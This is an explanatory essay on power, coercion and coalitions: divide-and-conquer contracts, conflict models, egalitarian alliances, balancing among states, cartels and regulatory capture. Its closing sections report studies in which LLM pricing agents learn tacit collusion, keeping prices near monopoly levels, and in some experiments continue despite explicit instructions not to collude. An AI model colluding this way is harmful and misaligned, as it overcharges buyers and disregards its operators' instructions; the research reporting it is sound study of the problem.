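The king's subjects would be rid of him if they all stopped paying at once. In *Contracts and externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2006) asked whether people who can coordinate their answers are safe from this sort of exploitation. In their model, a principal offers contracts to several agents. An agent without a contract is free, and she is better off when more of the others are free too.

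In an invented example, three stallholders run a street market that attracts more customers when it has more stalls. Each earns 3 if all three stalls are open, 2 if only two are, and 1 if hers is the only one left. A supermarket owner wants them to close their stalls and work for him. He offers the first stallholder 3 plus a penny, and she accepts. The other two now earn 2 each, so he can hire the second for 2. The third then earns only 1, so she accepts 1. In total, he pays just over 6 to three people who had been earning 9 between them, even though each offer at least matched what the stallholder was earning when she accepted it.

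The owner can profit from this even if it is wasteful. If each of the three workers is worth 2.4 to him, he gains 7.2 and pays 6, for a profit of 1.2, while the stallholders lose 3 between them.

These stallholders are short-sighted, however. The second one accepts 2 because she is earning 2, without considering what will happen if she refuses. The owner could then hire the last stallholder for 2 and still gain 0.4, leaving the second on her own and earning 1. If she foresees this, she will accept an offer of 1 straight away.

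The first stallholder is in a stronger position. If she refuses, the next one can also hold out for 3, because the owner will not pay 3 for a single worker worth 2.4. To hire the other two, he would have to pay 3 and then 2, a total of 5 for workers worth 4.8, so he would give up and the first stallholder would keep her 3. He therefore has to pay her the full 3, and far-sighted stallholders sign for 3, 1 and 1. Looking ahead leaves them a point worse off, because the second stallholder now understands how weak her position is.

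Genicot and Ray found a similar break in the terms when the principal cannot return to an agent who has refused. The only equilibrium has two phases. The principal first makes simultaneous offers to a few agents, on terms that vary but are good. He then approaches the rest one after another, and the terms drop abruptly, rather than step by step as they did for the short-sighted stallholders. These later agents get close to the lowest of all the outside options, which is roughly what the last free agent would get alone.

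If the principal can come back to the same agent repeatedly, several equilibria are possible. In some of them the agents gain by holding him off for a while, because they keep their freedom in the meantime, but they have to give in after a finite time. An earlier version of the paper, *Contracts and Externalities* (2003), shows that as agents become more patient, the longest possible delay grows without limit. Yet their average payoff over time stays below what permanent freedom would give them, by a margin that does not shrink to zero, because more patient agents also care more about the long period after they give in.

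### Contracts that change what refusal is worth

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) gives a general account of many such cases, from company takeovers to patent licences. A principal deals with each of several agents, and each agent's welfare depends on the other agents' contracts as well as her own. If everybody can see the offers, the principal needs to leave each agent only what she would get by refusing, and he keeps the rest of the group's combined payoff. He can therefore gain by increasing that total or by making refusal worse for the agents. The second motive can lead him to choose contracts that reduce the total.

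If each new contract hurts the people who have not signed, the party offering the contracts signs too many, because each one makes the remaining people easier to hire. If contracts help those people, that party signs too few. For example, as a corporate raider who would loot a company buys more shares, the remaining shares lose value, so their owners become readier to sell. If the raider would run the company well, the remaining shares rise in value and their owners prefer to keep them.

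Segal's model also covers exclusive contracts, in which a monopolist pays customers to promise not to buy from a rival. Suppose there are three customers, each of whom would gain 3 if a cheaper rival entered the market, and the rival will enter only if at least two of them are free to buy from it. The monopolist makes 2.5 on each customer as long as the rival stays out. It can keep the rival out by paying two customers 3 each, which leaves it with 1.5 of its 7.5. The third customer gets no offer and loses 3. Together the customers and the monopolist have 7.5, instead of the 9 they would have had if the rival had entered.

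The monopolist does even better if each customer expects the other two to sign. A lone refusal would then not bring the rival in, so each customer might as well sign for next to nothing. This version relies on the customers' pessimism about one another, as the king does. Paying two of the customers in full works even when they expect one another to refuse, as it does with the first stallholder. Economists call such offers divide and conquer. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, gives a general method for a principal who cannot count on agents' pessimism. He ranks the agents by a weight that depends on their payoffs and designs the offers so that the first does best to accept, whatever the others do. The next does best to accept once she knows that the first will, and so on down the list.

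Divide and conquer depends on agents knowing about one another's offers. The second stallholder accepts poor terms because she can see that the first has gone. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that the tactic cannot work in equilibrium if offers are private and an agent who receives a surprising offer does not change her beliefs about the others' offers. Secrecy can therefore prevent a principal from using the tactic, but it does not make the outcome efficient. In Segal's model, a principal who bargains in private can no longer promise an agent that he will take account of the harm his other deals do to her.

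The principal is strongest when he can make each contract depend on which agents accept. Segal showed that the principal then chooses the arrangement with the largest total payoff and threatens anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available. Everyone accepts, so the punishment is never carried out. The outcome is efficient, but the agents get as little as possible, much as in the bargain under threat of a raid.

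This requires that one agent's refusal change everything, which is hard to believe in a large group. Segal considered what happens if each acceptance has a small chance of getting lost in the post. With enough agents, some acceptances will almost certainly go missing, so the principal cannot treat every missing answer as a deliberate refusal. Each agent then has almost no effect on the outcome, and the inefficiency returns.

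### Did they agree voluntarily?

Everyone in these models makes the best choice available to them. Basu intended his landlord model partly as a challenge to Milton and Rose Friedman's argument that a voluntary exchange will not take place unless both parties believe they will benefit. The labourer is better off taking the job than refusing it, but he would have been better off still if the landlord had never turned up.

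Basu compares the labourer with a man who meets a mugger in an alley. Suppose the man's happiness is 100 with his watch and his life, 90 without the watch, and zero if the mugger kills him. Once the mugger has drawn his gun, handing over the watch is the best choice, yet hardly anyone would call it voluntary, because the man has lost the option of keeping both his watch and his life. A customer in a shop, by contrast, can leave without buying anything and be no worse off than when she came in. To apply this test to the village, Basu imagines the labourer, landlord and merchant on separate islands, with the merchant trading with both of the others. When the labourer first meets the landlord, he loses the option of trading with the merchant alone, so his position is like that of the man in the alley.

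A defender of the landlord could reply that the mugger threatens to take something that belongs to his victim, whereas the labourer has no right to the merchant's custom, and the landlord and the merchant each have a right to choose their trading partners. But the landlord is also using that right to interfere with a trade that two other people want. Although a boycott is a much milder threat than a gun, the comparison with the mugger seems fair in that respect.

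Basu's test counts too many cases as coercion. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery across the road cannot get back to her normal state either, but the new baker has not coerced her. The landlord harms the labourer only if the labourer refuses, whereas the new baker's success does not depend on any answer from the old one. This difference seems to matter more than whether the person harmed can return to how things were.

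The last stallholder is a harder case. Nobody threatened her, and the owner's offer of 1 was as good as any option she had left. She lost 2 when the others closed their stalls, and the owner paid the first of them enough to have no complaint. If he meant to worsen her position so that she would sign for less, he did something like what the landlord did, but each contract by itself looks like ordinary hiring. *Dyads, Triads, and the Theory of Exchange* treats three-sided dealings in general as a mixture of liberty and coercion, which describes her case better than either word alone. Her signature shows only that, by the time she received the offer, refusing would have been no better for her.

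### Refusing together, and banning separate deals

The king's subjects could free themselves without a binding agreement. If all three expect the others to refuse, each scores 1 by refusing, and nobody gains by paying again. Reaching that point is hard because, Basu suggests, the king would also count anyone who tried to organise a revolt as disloyal. The first person to speak up is therefore in danger if too few others join. A public sign that many people are ready to refuse could bring down a king whose subjects had obeyed him for years.

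Confidence in one another is not enough for the stallholders, because the first gains a penny by signing even if she is sure that the others will refuse. They need a pact that binds her, or a payment that makes her better off staying. If each worker is worth 2.4 to the owner, the stallholders can afford such a payment, because they earn 9 between them in a full market and he cannot pay more than 7.2 in total without making a loss.

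A rule against separate deals would have the same effect. Suppose the owner must either hire all three stallholders under one contract or hire none of them, and the market carries on as before if they turn him down. The table compares this with separate offers to far-sighted stallholders.

| Worth of each worker to the owner | Separate offers | Stallholders' total with separate offers | Stallholders' total under the rule |
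|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 9, because there is no deal |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | At least 9 |

If each worker is worth 4, the owner will go on hiring whatever the first stallholder does. She knows that refusing would leave her alone with 1, so she accepts 1, and the others follow. The stallholders get less because they are worth more to him. Under the rule against separate deals, the hiring still goes ahead, since 12 is more than 9, but at least 6 moves from the owner to the stallholders. When each worker is worth only 2.4, the rule prevents a takeover that would have destroyed value. Unions that bargain for a whole workforce rely on similar reasoning.

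A joint contract protects the stallholders only if turning it down leaves the market intact. The principal in Segal's last case also offers everyone a single scheme, but he writes it so that anyone who refuses gets the harshest available punishment.

A milder rule would require the principal to offer everyone the same terms. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied this rule alongside a ban on steering agents towards the principal's preferred outcome, and found that both typically reduce inefficiency. In the monopolist example, equal terms alone may not help, because the three customers might all sign for almost nothing if each expects the others to. If the monopolist also cannot create that expectation, confident customers will hold out for 3 each. Buying all three would then cost 9, more than the 7.5 it would earn. Segal found that both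 rules have little or no effect where agents become less eager to sign as others do, because the principal then cannot use the expectation that others will sign to persuade each agent.

If one kind of contract is banned, the landlord may be able to offer another. In *The effects on agrarian contracts of a governmental intervention into bonded labor*, Hatlebakk (2006) studied a government measure that ended one form of bonded labour in western Nepal. Landlords and labourers moved to sharecropping, in which the cultivator keeps part of the harvest. Hatlebakk proposes, as one of the mechanisms behind the old contracts, that the alternative of casual labour depended on the agrarian system itself. A ban on bonded labour improves a labourer's bargaining position only as far as it improves what he can get by refusing the landlord's offer.

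## When do the weak unite against the strong?

Mara had no way to resist Tom when he threatened her barn. If she could have made weapons, she would have had good reason to spend more of her year on them than he did. Hirshleifer (1991) observed in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller contenders often gain ground on richer ones, and argued that they do so because they benefit from putting a larger share of their resources into the struggle. If he was right, unequal power need not lead to dominance even when a weak party stands alone. Several weak parties may also be able to combine.

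### Why the poorer side fights harder

Economists describe a struggle with a contest function, which turns each side's effort into a chance of winning. In the most common form, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, traces to Gordon Tullock, the ratio of the two sides' chances equals the ratio of their efforts raised to a power m:

p₁/p₂ = (C₁/C₂)ᵐ

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sides' chances of winning, or their shares of the prize if they divide it, and C₁ and C₂ are their efforts. The exponent m measures decisiveness. A side that puts in twice its opponent's effort wins 67% of the time if m is 1, and 97% if m is 5.

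*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) sets out a model in which each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Suppose a rich village has 200 days of labour and a poor one has 100. Each village splits its days between farming, which yields one sack of grain a day, and making weapons, and the two then fight over the combined harvest. If each village's share of the harvest equals its share of the weapons (m = 1), each spends 75 days on weapons. The rich village grows 125 sacks and the poor one 25, but each ends up with 75.

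Each village stops at 75 days because another day of making weapons would bring it no net gain. The extra day would raise its share of the 150 sacks by 1/300, which is worth half a sack, but it would also shrink the harvest by one sack, of which the village would have received half. This calculation is the same for both villages because who grew the grain doesn't affect how it is divided. The poor village therefore puts 75% of its labour into weapons, while the rich one puts in 37.5%.

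The gap between the villages has disappeared, but both have less than the 200 and 100 sacks they would have had if they had never met. A much poorer village can gain from the encounter. If it has 100 days of labour and the other village has 800, it makes only weapons and ends up with 200 sacks.

| Labour (rich, poor) | m | Days spent on weapons | Sacks each ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100 | 1 | 75, 75 | 75, 75 |
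| 800, 100 | 1 | 200, 100 | 400, 200 |
| 200, 100 | 5 | 119, 100 | 57, 24 |

In the last row, fighting is much more decisive. The poor village puts all its labour into weapons and would put in more if it had more. The rich village puts in only 19 more days than the poor one, but this small lead wins it about 70% of the grain. It started with twice the poor village's resources and ends up with 2.4 times its income. With these starting resources, the gap closes completely if m is 2 or less, narrows if m is between 2 and about 4.3, and widens above that. Hirshleifer likewise concluded that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only if conflict is decisive enough.

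It is hard to say which real struggles are that decisive. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions. They also warn that incomes need not become equal if the two sides' contributions to production complement each other, unlike the villages' harvests, which are simply added together.

The paradox does not always make the two sides more equal, either. Suppose two farmers have 100 days each, but one grows four sacks a day and the other only one. At m = 1, the better farmer spends about 42 days on weapons and the other about 83, because the better farmer loses four times as many sacks for each day away from the fields. The worse farmer ends up with 167 sacks and the better one with 83. The advantage goes to the side that gives up least by fighting, which may be a poor villager or a warlord who farms badly.

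The weaker side may also decide not to fight. Under the formula above, a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent who makes any, so complete submission is never the best choice. Hirshleifer compared this formula with one in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts. He thought the second suited wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. In one of his examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66 units of effort, and the second commits none but still gets about 7% of the prize. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) found that this kind of contest has a single equilibrium, which may be peace, submission, insurgency or war.

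Payments can also replace fighting. In a model by Corchón and a co-author (2009), one country can often prevent a war by paying the other. Usually the rich country pays the poor one, much as the paradox of power would suggest, but the poor country pays if the rich one is good enough at fighting.

### Bands that restrain their strongest members

Within a group, several weak members can act together against a strong one. Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, argued that nomadic hunter-gatherers routinely do this. In his view, people are naturally inclined to dominate others but resent being dominated themselves. In small bands, the resentful majority forms a coalition that keeps would-be bullies down. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the pyramid of power is upside down, with the rank and file on top.

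His best evidence comes from Richard Lee's fieldwork among the !Kung of the Kalahari in southern Africa. A !Kung hunter who has killed a large animal must come home quietly and say he saw almost nothing. When the others go to fetch the meat, they complain loudly that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. A healer told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat begins to think of himself as a chief, and that the insults "cool his heart". The owner of the first arrow to hit an animal distributes the meat. Since the men often trade arrows, the best hunter frequently doesn't get to distribute the meat from his own kill.

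Other bands have gone further than ridicule. The Utku, an Inuit group in northern Canada, ostracised the anthropologist Jean Briggs for three months for showing anger, although she was living with them as an adopted daughter. The Netsilik, another Inuit people, once executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists disobedience, desertion and removal among the other methods anthropologists have recorded.

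These cases show that people can keep a strong individual in check without a state or a written rule, but it is harder to know how typical the cases are. Boehm surveyed hundreds of societies without careful sampling. The reports varied enormously in quality, and very few described a political crisis in detail. He suggests that anthropologists who stay for a year or two rarely see one. That is plausible, but it also means the evidence for the harshest sanctions is thin.

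Boehm's claims about prehistory are less secure. In *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control* (2000), he infers what early politics was like largely from modern nomads and apes, and he acknowledges that archaeology offers little direct evidence on social control. David Graeber and David Wengrow, among others, have since argued that early societies were politically much more varied. Some researchers, including David Erdal and Andrew Whiten, have also objected to Boehm's term.

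The equality Boehm describes holds mainly among male heads of households. He notes that authority develops more freely inside families, and that men often dominate their wives, though the degree varies between bands. An Ona man in Tierra del Fuego told a visiting scientist that his people had many chiefs: "The men are all captains and all the women are sailors." A coalition against domination can therefore protect its own members while leaving others subordinate.

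Such coalitions can also lapse. According to Boehm, people who settle in one place often remain suspicious of authority for a time, but hierarchy can return quickly once they stop guarding against it. One reason he gives is that strong leadership has advantages in larger groups.

### How a group-wide alliance can form

*Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) models how such an alliance might arise among people who do not plan it. Members of a group differ in fighting ability, and random pairs come into conflict. Other members may notice the conflict and help one side, and they are more likely to help someone they like. Those who win together then like each other more, opponents like each other less, and these feelings fade with time.

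A coalition's strength in the model is its members' average ability multiplied by the square of their number. Three members with abilities of 3, 4 and 5 average 4, so their strength is 4 × 3² = 36. Against a single opponent with an ability of 10, they win 36 times out of 46, or 78% of the time. If their abilities simply added up, as power did when three such members expelled a fourth from a junta, they would win only 55% of the time.

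In simulations, alliances appeared suddenly when the group became large enough, when members noticed enough of each other's conflicts, or when they remembered past help for long enough. These alliances did not always reduce inequality, because members of one could do far better than members of another. But when the young inherited their elders' friends and enemies, the largest alliance won more conflicts and so gained more recruits. Within a few generations, it could include everybody, and members then did about equally well despite large differences in fighting ability.

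Under some conditions, the alliance fell apart soon after absorbing the last outsider. Shared victories over outsiders had held it together, and its members could now fight only one another. Gavrilets and colleagues also speculate that equality became unstable in early civilisations because control of weapons, food or information began to matter more than numbers. They advise caution in applying the model to people today, because people weigh costs and benefits before taking sides, whereas the individuals in the model help those they like.

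Gossip may help people coordinate. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* describes another model with a sudden change to equality, in which gossip lets selfish individuals form coalitions against those who dominate. In both models, a group slightly below the threshold may look as if it will never resist, although a small change would start an alliance.

### States that resist and states that join

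States also have no higher authority to protect them from stronger neighbours. Scholars of international relations say a state balances when it builds up arms or alliances against a stronger power, and bandwagons when it joins that power. Napoleon's neighbours did both. Austria and Russia fought him in 1805 while Prussia stayed out. Prussia fought him in 1806, after Austria had made peace, and lost badly. By then many smaller German states had joined him, and in 1812 even Prussia and Austria supplied troops for his invasion of Russia. When the invasion failed, both changed sides, and the coalition they joined forced him to abdicate in 1814.

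Prussia and Austria had reason to fear Napoleon throughout. The main change between 1812 and 1813 was probably in their chances of resisting him successfully. A weak state that resists alone may lose everything, so it has to judge whether enough others will join in, and the others face the same problem. Basu's king relied on people doubting that others would join them.

Modern Europe provides the best-known evidence for balancing. Coalitions held back Louis XIV and defeated Napoleon and Hitler, and no state has permanently subdued the rest of the continent. Balancing has failed elsewhere. In ancient China, six states repeatedly allied against Qin but also made separate deals with it, and Qin conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC.

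States seem to balance against stronger powers often, but not reliably. The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1994 that even in Europe, states often hid from a threat or joined the stronger side. In 2007, William Wohlforth and colleagues published eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years of international politics and found no general tendency towards balance. Poulshock (2019), in *The Foundations of Political Realism*, cites both works as evidence against some specific predictions of balance of power theory, and adds that the theory draws mostly on modern European history.

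Poulshock's network model of these choices draws on political realism, the view that agents with no common authority over them pursue power for their own security. Each agent has some power, which it can spend on helping or harming others. In the main simulations, a unit spent on help gives the recipient 2 units, and a unit spent on harm destroys 3. Agents want to be powerful in absolute terms, but they also want their rivals weak and divided. An agent's score is its own power raised to the exponent 2.25, divided by the sum of the squares of everyone's power.

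In the model, a weak agent may do better by paying tribute to a much stronger one than by remaining alone and unprotected. But a dominant agent also gives the others more reason to unite. When two small agents begin to cooperate, their scores rise by a factor of 2.7 if all the agents are equal in size, and by 4.7 if one of the others is much larger.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Agents know everyone's power and relationships, and they judge a situation as if nobody would ever change policy again. They therefore don't have to guess how others will respond, which is the hardest part of the decision. The model has no geography, institutions or deception, and Poulshock chose the numerical settings because they seemed to produce the desired behaviour. The model can show how the incentives interact, but it is not evidence of how often states balance against stronger ones.

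### What keeps the weak apart

A calculation with Poulshock's scoring formula shows why each weak agent may leave the fighting to the others. Suppose one agent has 5 units of power and three others have 1 each. Each of the three can spend 0.4 units on an attack that destroys 1.2 units of the strong agent's power. Suppose also that the strong agent does not fight back, which keeps the sums simple. The table gives the scores after one round, multiplied by 100.

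| Number of attackers | Strong agent's remaining power | Each attacker's score | Each bystander's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | – | 3.6 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 10.4 | – |

All three do much better if they all attack together than if none of them does. Yet each does better by staying out, whatever the other two do. A lone attacker's score falls from 3.6 to 1.9, and when two agents attack, the third scores 11.8 by staying out and 10.4 by joining them. In Poulshock's own simulations, in which the strong agent does fight back, bystanders also gain from a rebellion and most rebels lose something by taking part. Each rebel's position improves as others join, so promises to join matter a great deal, but they are hard to enforce.

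The strong party can make staying out even more attractive. In another of Poulshock's examples, it helps one of two allies and attacks the other, so the favoured ally does better by changing sides than by standing by its partner. Napoleon offered Prussia Hanover after his victory in 1805, and Prussia took it. The following summer, the Prussians learned that he had offered Hanover back to Britain, which helped cause the war they fought largely without Austria. Separate offers work on states much as they did on the stallholders, and whoever makes them may not keep their word once the coalition has broken up.

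People can't join a resistance they don't know about. In the model by Gavrilets and colleagues, alliances form only if enough members notice one another's conflicts, and near that threshold a small fall in awareness could prevent any alliance from forming. A ruler might cause such a fall by watching meetings or punishing gossip, without disarming anyone. Surveillance also increases the danger of speaking first, which the king's subjects faced.

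Sometimes the weak recognise the threat too late. Poulshock describes a network in which one agent is small but has many cooperative relationships. Its size makes it look harmless, but its connections let it grow faster than the others until it rivals the largest agent. Allies who compare only present strength would miss the danger while it was still easy to deal with. They may also have good reason to hesitate, since many fast-growing neighbours never become a threat and attacking one early is certain to bring losses.

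Would-be rebels also have to consider who will lead them afterwards. When Poulshock simulated a general rebellion against a dominant agent, the largest subordinate gained most. By the model's forward-looking measure, only that subordinate preferred an all-out rebellion to the existing order. The victors then formed a new hierarchy, though in one example all the rebels eventually ended up better off than before, even under a new ruler. But the member with the strongest reason to start a rebellion may also be the most likely to dominate its allies later. A coalition of near equals carries less of this risk, but it may have no member who gains enough from victory to go first.

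## When does cooperation among a few harm everyone else?

An alliance of equals may do serious harm even without a ruler, because its members may gain by making outsiders worse off. Suppose two mills supply a town with flour, which they produce for 4 coins a sack. Each week, ten people would pay up to 11 coins for one sack, ten more would pay up to 10, and so on down to ten who would pay only 1. The mills set their prices in whole coins. Buyers go to the cheaper mill, or split evenly between the two if the prices are equal.

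If both mills charge 8, each sells 20 sacks and makes a profit of 80. A mill that drops its price to 7 attracts all the buyers, sells 50 sacks and makes a profit of 150. The other can then cut its price to 6, and the undercutting continues until both charge 5, where a further cut would leave no profit. They would earn more as a cartel, a group of sellers who restrain competition among themselves.

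| | Mills compete | Mills form a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a sack | 5 | 8 |
| Sacks sold | 70 | 40 |
| Profit of each mill | 35 | 80 |
| Buyers' total gain (what the flour is worth to them, minus the price) | 210 | 60 |

The cartel raises the mills' combined profit by 90 but costs buyers 150. The 40 people who still buy flour pay 3 more each, or 120 in total, and those who stop buying lose another 30. The town as a whole loses 60, because 30 people go without flour that was worth more to them than it cost to produce.

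### How a cartel lasts without a contract

Courts do not enforce agreements to fix prices, so each mill could promise to charge 8 and then cheat. But the mills compete every week. Suppose each charges 8 until the other charges less, and from then on charges 5. A mill that cheats earns 70 more in the first week and 45 less in every later week. Cheating does not pay if the mill values each week's profit at least 61% as much as the previous week's.

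Secrecy makes cheating more tempting. If a price cut took two weeks to discover, the mills would have to value the next week at least 78% as much as the current one. Having more sellers also makes cheating more tempting. With five mills the figure is 87%, because each gets a smaller share of the cartel's profit but can still capture the whole market by cheating.

The mills never have to discuss any of this, because in tacit collusion sellers keep prices high by watching and responding to one another. They still have to worry that a third mill could open and charge 7, unless a law keeps newcomers out.

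### Why ten firms can defeat ten million people

Suppose ten firms want such a law. Each firm would gain 1 million, and ten million people would each lose 2 through higher prices. The firms would gain 10 million and the public would lose 20 million. The firms would lose badly in a referendum where everyone understood the stakes, but the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why they may get their law anyway.

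If a lobbying campaign costs 600,000, any one of the firms could pay for it alone and still gain 400,000. If it costs 5 million, the firms can pay 500,000 each, and they will soon notice if one of them doesn't pay. With 0.10 from each person, the public could fund a 1 million campaign against the law, and everyone would be 1.90 better off if it succeeded. But one person's 0.10 makes no noticeable difference, and people who keep their money benefit equally from a victory. Most people also value an hour of their time at more than the 2 they stand to lose, so they have little reason to spend even that long reading about the law, and many will never hear of it.

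Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson pointed out that unions and professional associations attract members with benefits that outsiders don't get, such as insurance, or make membership compulsory. Sometimes one person has a large stake in a large group's cause. A lawyer who sued for all ten million people and kept a quarter of the 20 million in damages would receive 5 million, five times what any of the firms stood to gain. People also give money to causes that bring them nothing, which Olson's theory does not explain well. Small groups can also fail to organise, as the ten firms would if each waited for another to pay.

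In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson added that a coalition including much of society has a reason to limit the harm it does, because its own members bear much of it. If the firms' owners also bore half of the public's losses, the law would cost them as much as it brought in. A coalition is most dangerous to outsiders when it is strong enough to get its way but too small to bear much of the loss.

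### Do regulators serve the industries they regulate?

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can keep out newcomers, hold back substitute products and set minimum prices, all of which are hard for a private cartel to do. In return, an industry can offer politicians votes and money. It also follows every decision closely, unlike most of its customers.

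The history of American airlines partly supports Stigler's theory. Between 1938 and 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled interstate routes and fares, and it let no new major airlines into the market. Flights within California and Texas, which the board did not control, were much cheaper than interstate flights of similar length. But Congress then opened the industry to competition over the objections of most of the large airlines. Sam Peltzman's 1976 revision of the theory better explains such defeats, because it assumes that politicians weigh an industry's support against that of consumers and rarely give either side everything.

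Some of the best evidence for capture concerns individual officials. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to work for. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests the patents were of lower quality.

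Regulators may also favour an industry because they rely on it for information. A drug company knows more about its product than anyone else, and officials who depend on its data may come to share its view without wanting anything in return. Daniel Carpenter (2004) showed in a model of drug approval that a regulator can treat established producers better than newcomers even if nobody has captured it. Moves between government and industry are ambiguous evidence of capture as well. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more American banking regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. If officials were earning those jobs through leniency, one would expect the opposite. Banks probably have more need of people who understand the rules when breaking them is costly.

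A rule that benefits an industry is therefore not enough to prove capture. Carpenter has proposed that researchers also show that the rule departs from the public interest and that the industry's efforts helped cause the departure. Few studies meet that standard. The patent study comes closer than most, but its result can't safely be extended to every regulator that is friendly to industry. The remedy also depends on why an agency favors the industry, since limits on officials' later employment will not help an agency that has no independent source of facts.

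### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Companies increasingly let software set their prices. In an influential experiment, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors (2020) used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which price earns the most after each recent pattern of prices. Pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other retaliated, and both later returned to the high price. But the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could exploit them. Other researchers have argued that such results can arise because the programs try too few alternatives.

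LLM agents, which are large language models set up to take actions, need no such training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two agents based on GPT-4 in charge of competing firms for 300 rounds. The agents could see recent prices and their own sales and profits, but they did not know how demand worked and could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. With a production cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged about 1.92.

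The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set included a reminder that lower prices usually bring more sales, and the average price in the final 50 rounds was 1.69. The other instead repeated the importance of profit. Agents given this second set charged higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and earned profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers repeated this version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79.

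Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans mentioned price wars, and most of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 0.04 on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about the same amount. The effects are small, but they support the idea that the prospect of retaliation helps keep prices up, as it does for the mills.

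LLM agents can also collude by dividing a market between them, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when choosing quantities of several goods.

### When the sellers differ

Real competitors may use different software, have different data and plan over different periods. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such differences with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

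| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results match the mill calculations, where impatience, poor information and extra sellers all made cheating more attractive. The three-agent markets are an exception, although they took longer to settle. A difference in ability did not help buyers either. When a larger version of the model faced a smaller one, the smaller one followed the larger one's lead, and prices were still 21% above the competitive level.

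Having four sellers in a market does not always protect buyers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) set up markets with four firms, using the cheapest models from four companies. When all four firms used Claude, they earned 79% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. The share was 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. Firms using GPT earned none of it, because their prices drifted so high that they lost too many customers. Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion.

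Firms in these markets had a strong incentive to cheat. Each firm earned about 0.08 a round under competition and 0.20 in a perfect cartel, but a firm that undercut the cartel could earn 0.34 while the others fell back to 0.08. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest price and earned less than Claude or DeepSeek because they priced slightly below it. The firm that leads a cartel may therefore gain less than its followers.

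The information an agent receives can matter more than the model behind it. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM agents kept prices high when they saw a full record that included their rival's prices. Agents that periodically received summaries of their own results moved towards competitive prices. In markets where two sellers offer identical goods, most of the older learning algorithms in the study ended near competitive prices.

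In one run, an LLM agent faced a simple program that nobody had designed to collude. The program raised its price when it made a sale and lowered it when it didn't. From the third round, the agent matched the program's price. The two then split every sale, so the program kept raising its price, and by round 21 both were charging the maximum.

Telling AI agents not to collude does not reliably stop them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports experiments in which DeepSeek-R1 agents kept prices high despite explicit instructions not to collude. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini did respond to such instructions. Lee describes another 2026 study, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a written prohibition did not.

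### Does this happen in real markets?

Sceptics object that laboratory markets are too simple, because real sellers face uncertain demand, new competitors and changing costs, any of which might break up tacit collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that this objection would count against any simulation, and that real markets also have features that make collusion easier, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. The second reply is better. The first doesn't answer the objection, because the experiments themselves show how much the outcome depends on details such as the number of sellers and what they can see.

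The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. If the software had merely predicted demand better, a single adopter should have benefited too. However, the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software from changes in their pricing, and the software predated LLM agents. Tacit collusion by algorithms in real markets seems likely, but nobody has good estimates of how common it is among LLM agents.

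Such collusion is hard to punish because antitrust law generally requires proof of an agreement, and tacit collusion is largely legal. Courts and legislators tolerated this partly because they thought people could rarely keep prices high without talking. American authorities have found it easier to act against data sharing. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, concerned the exchange of information through the software.

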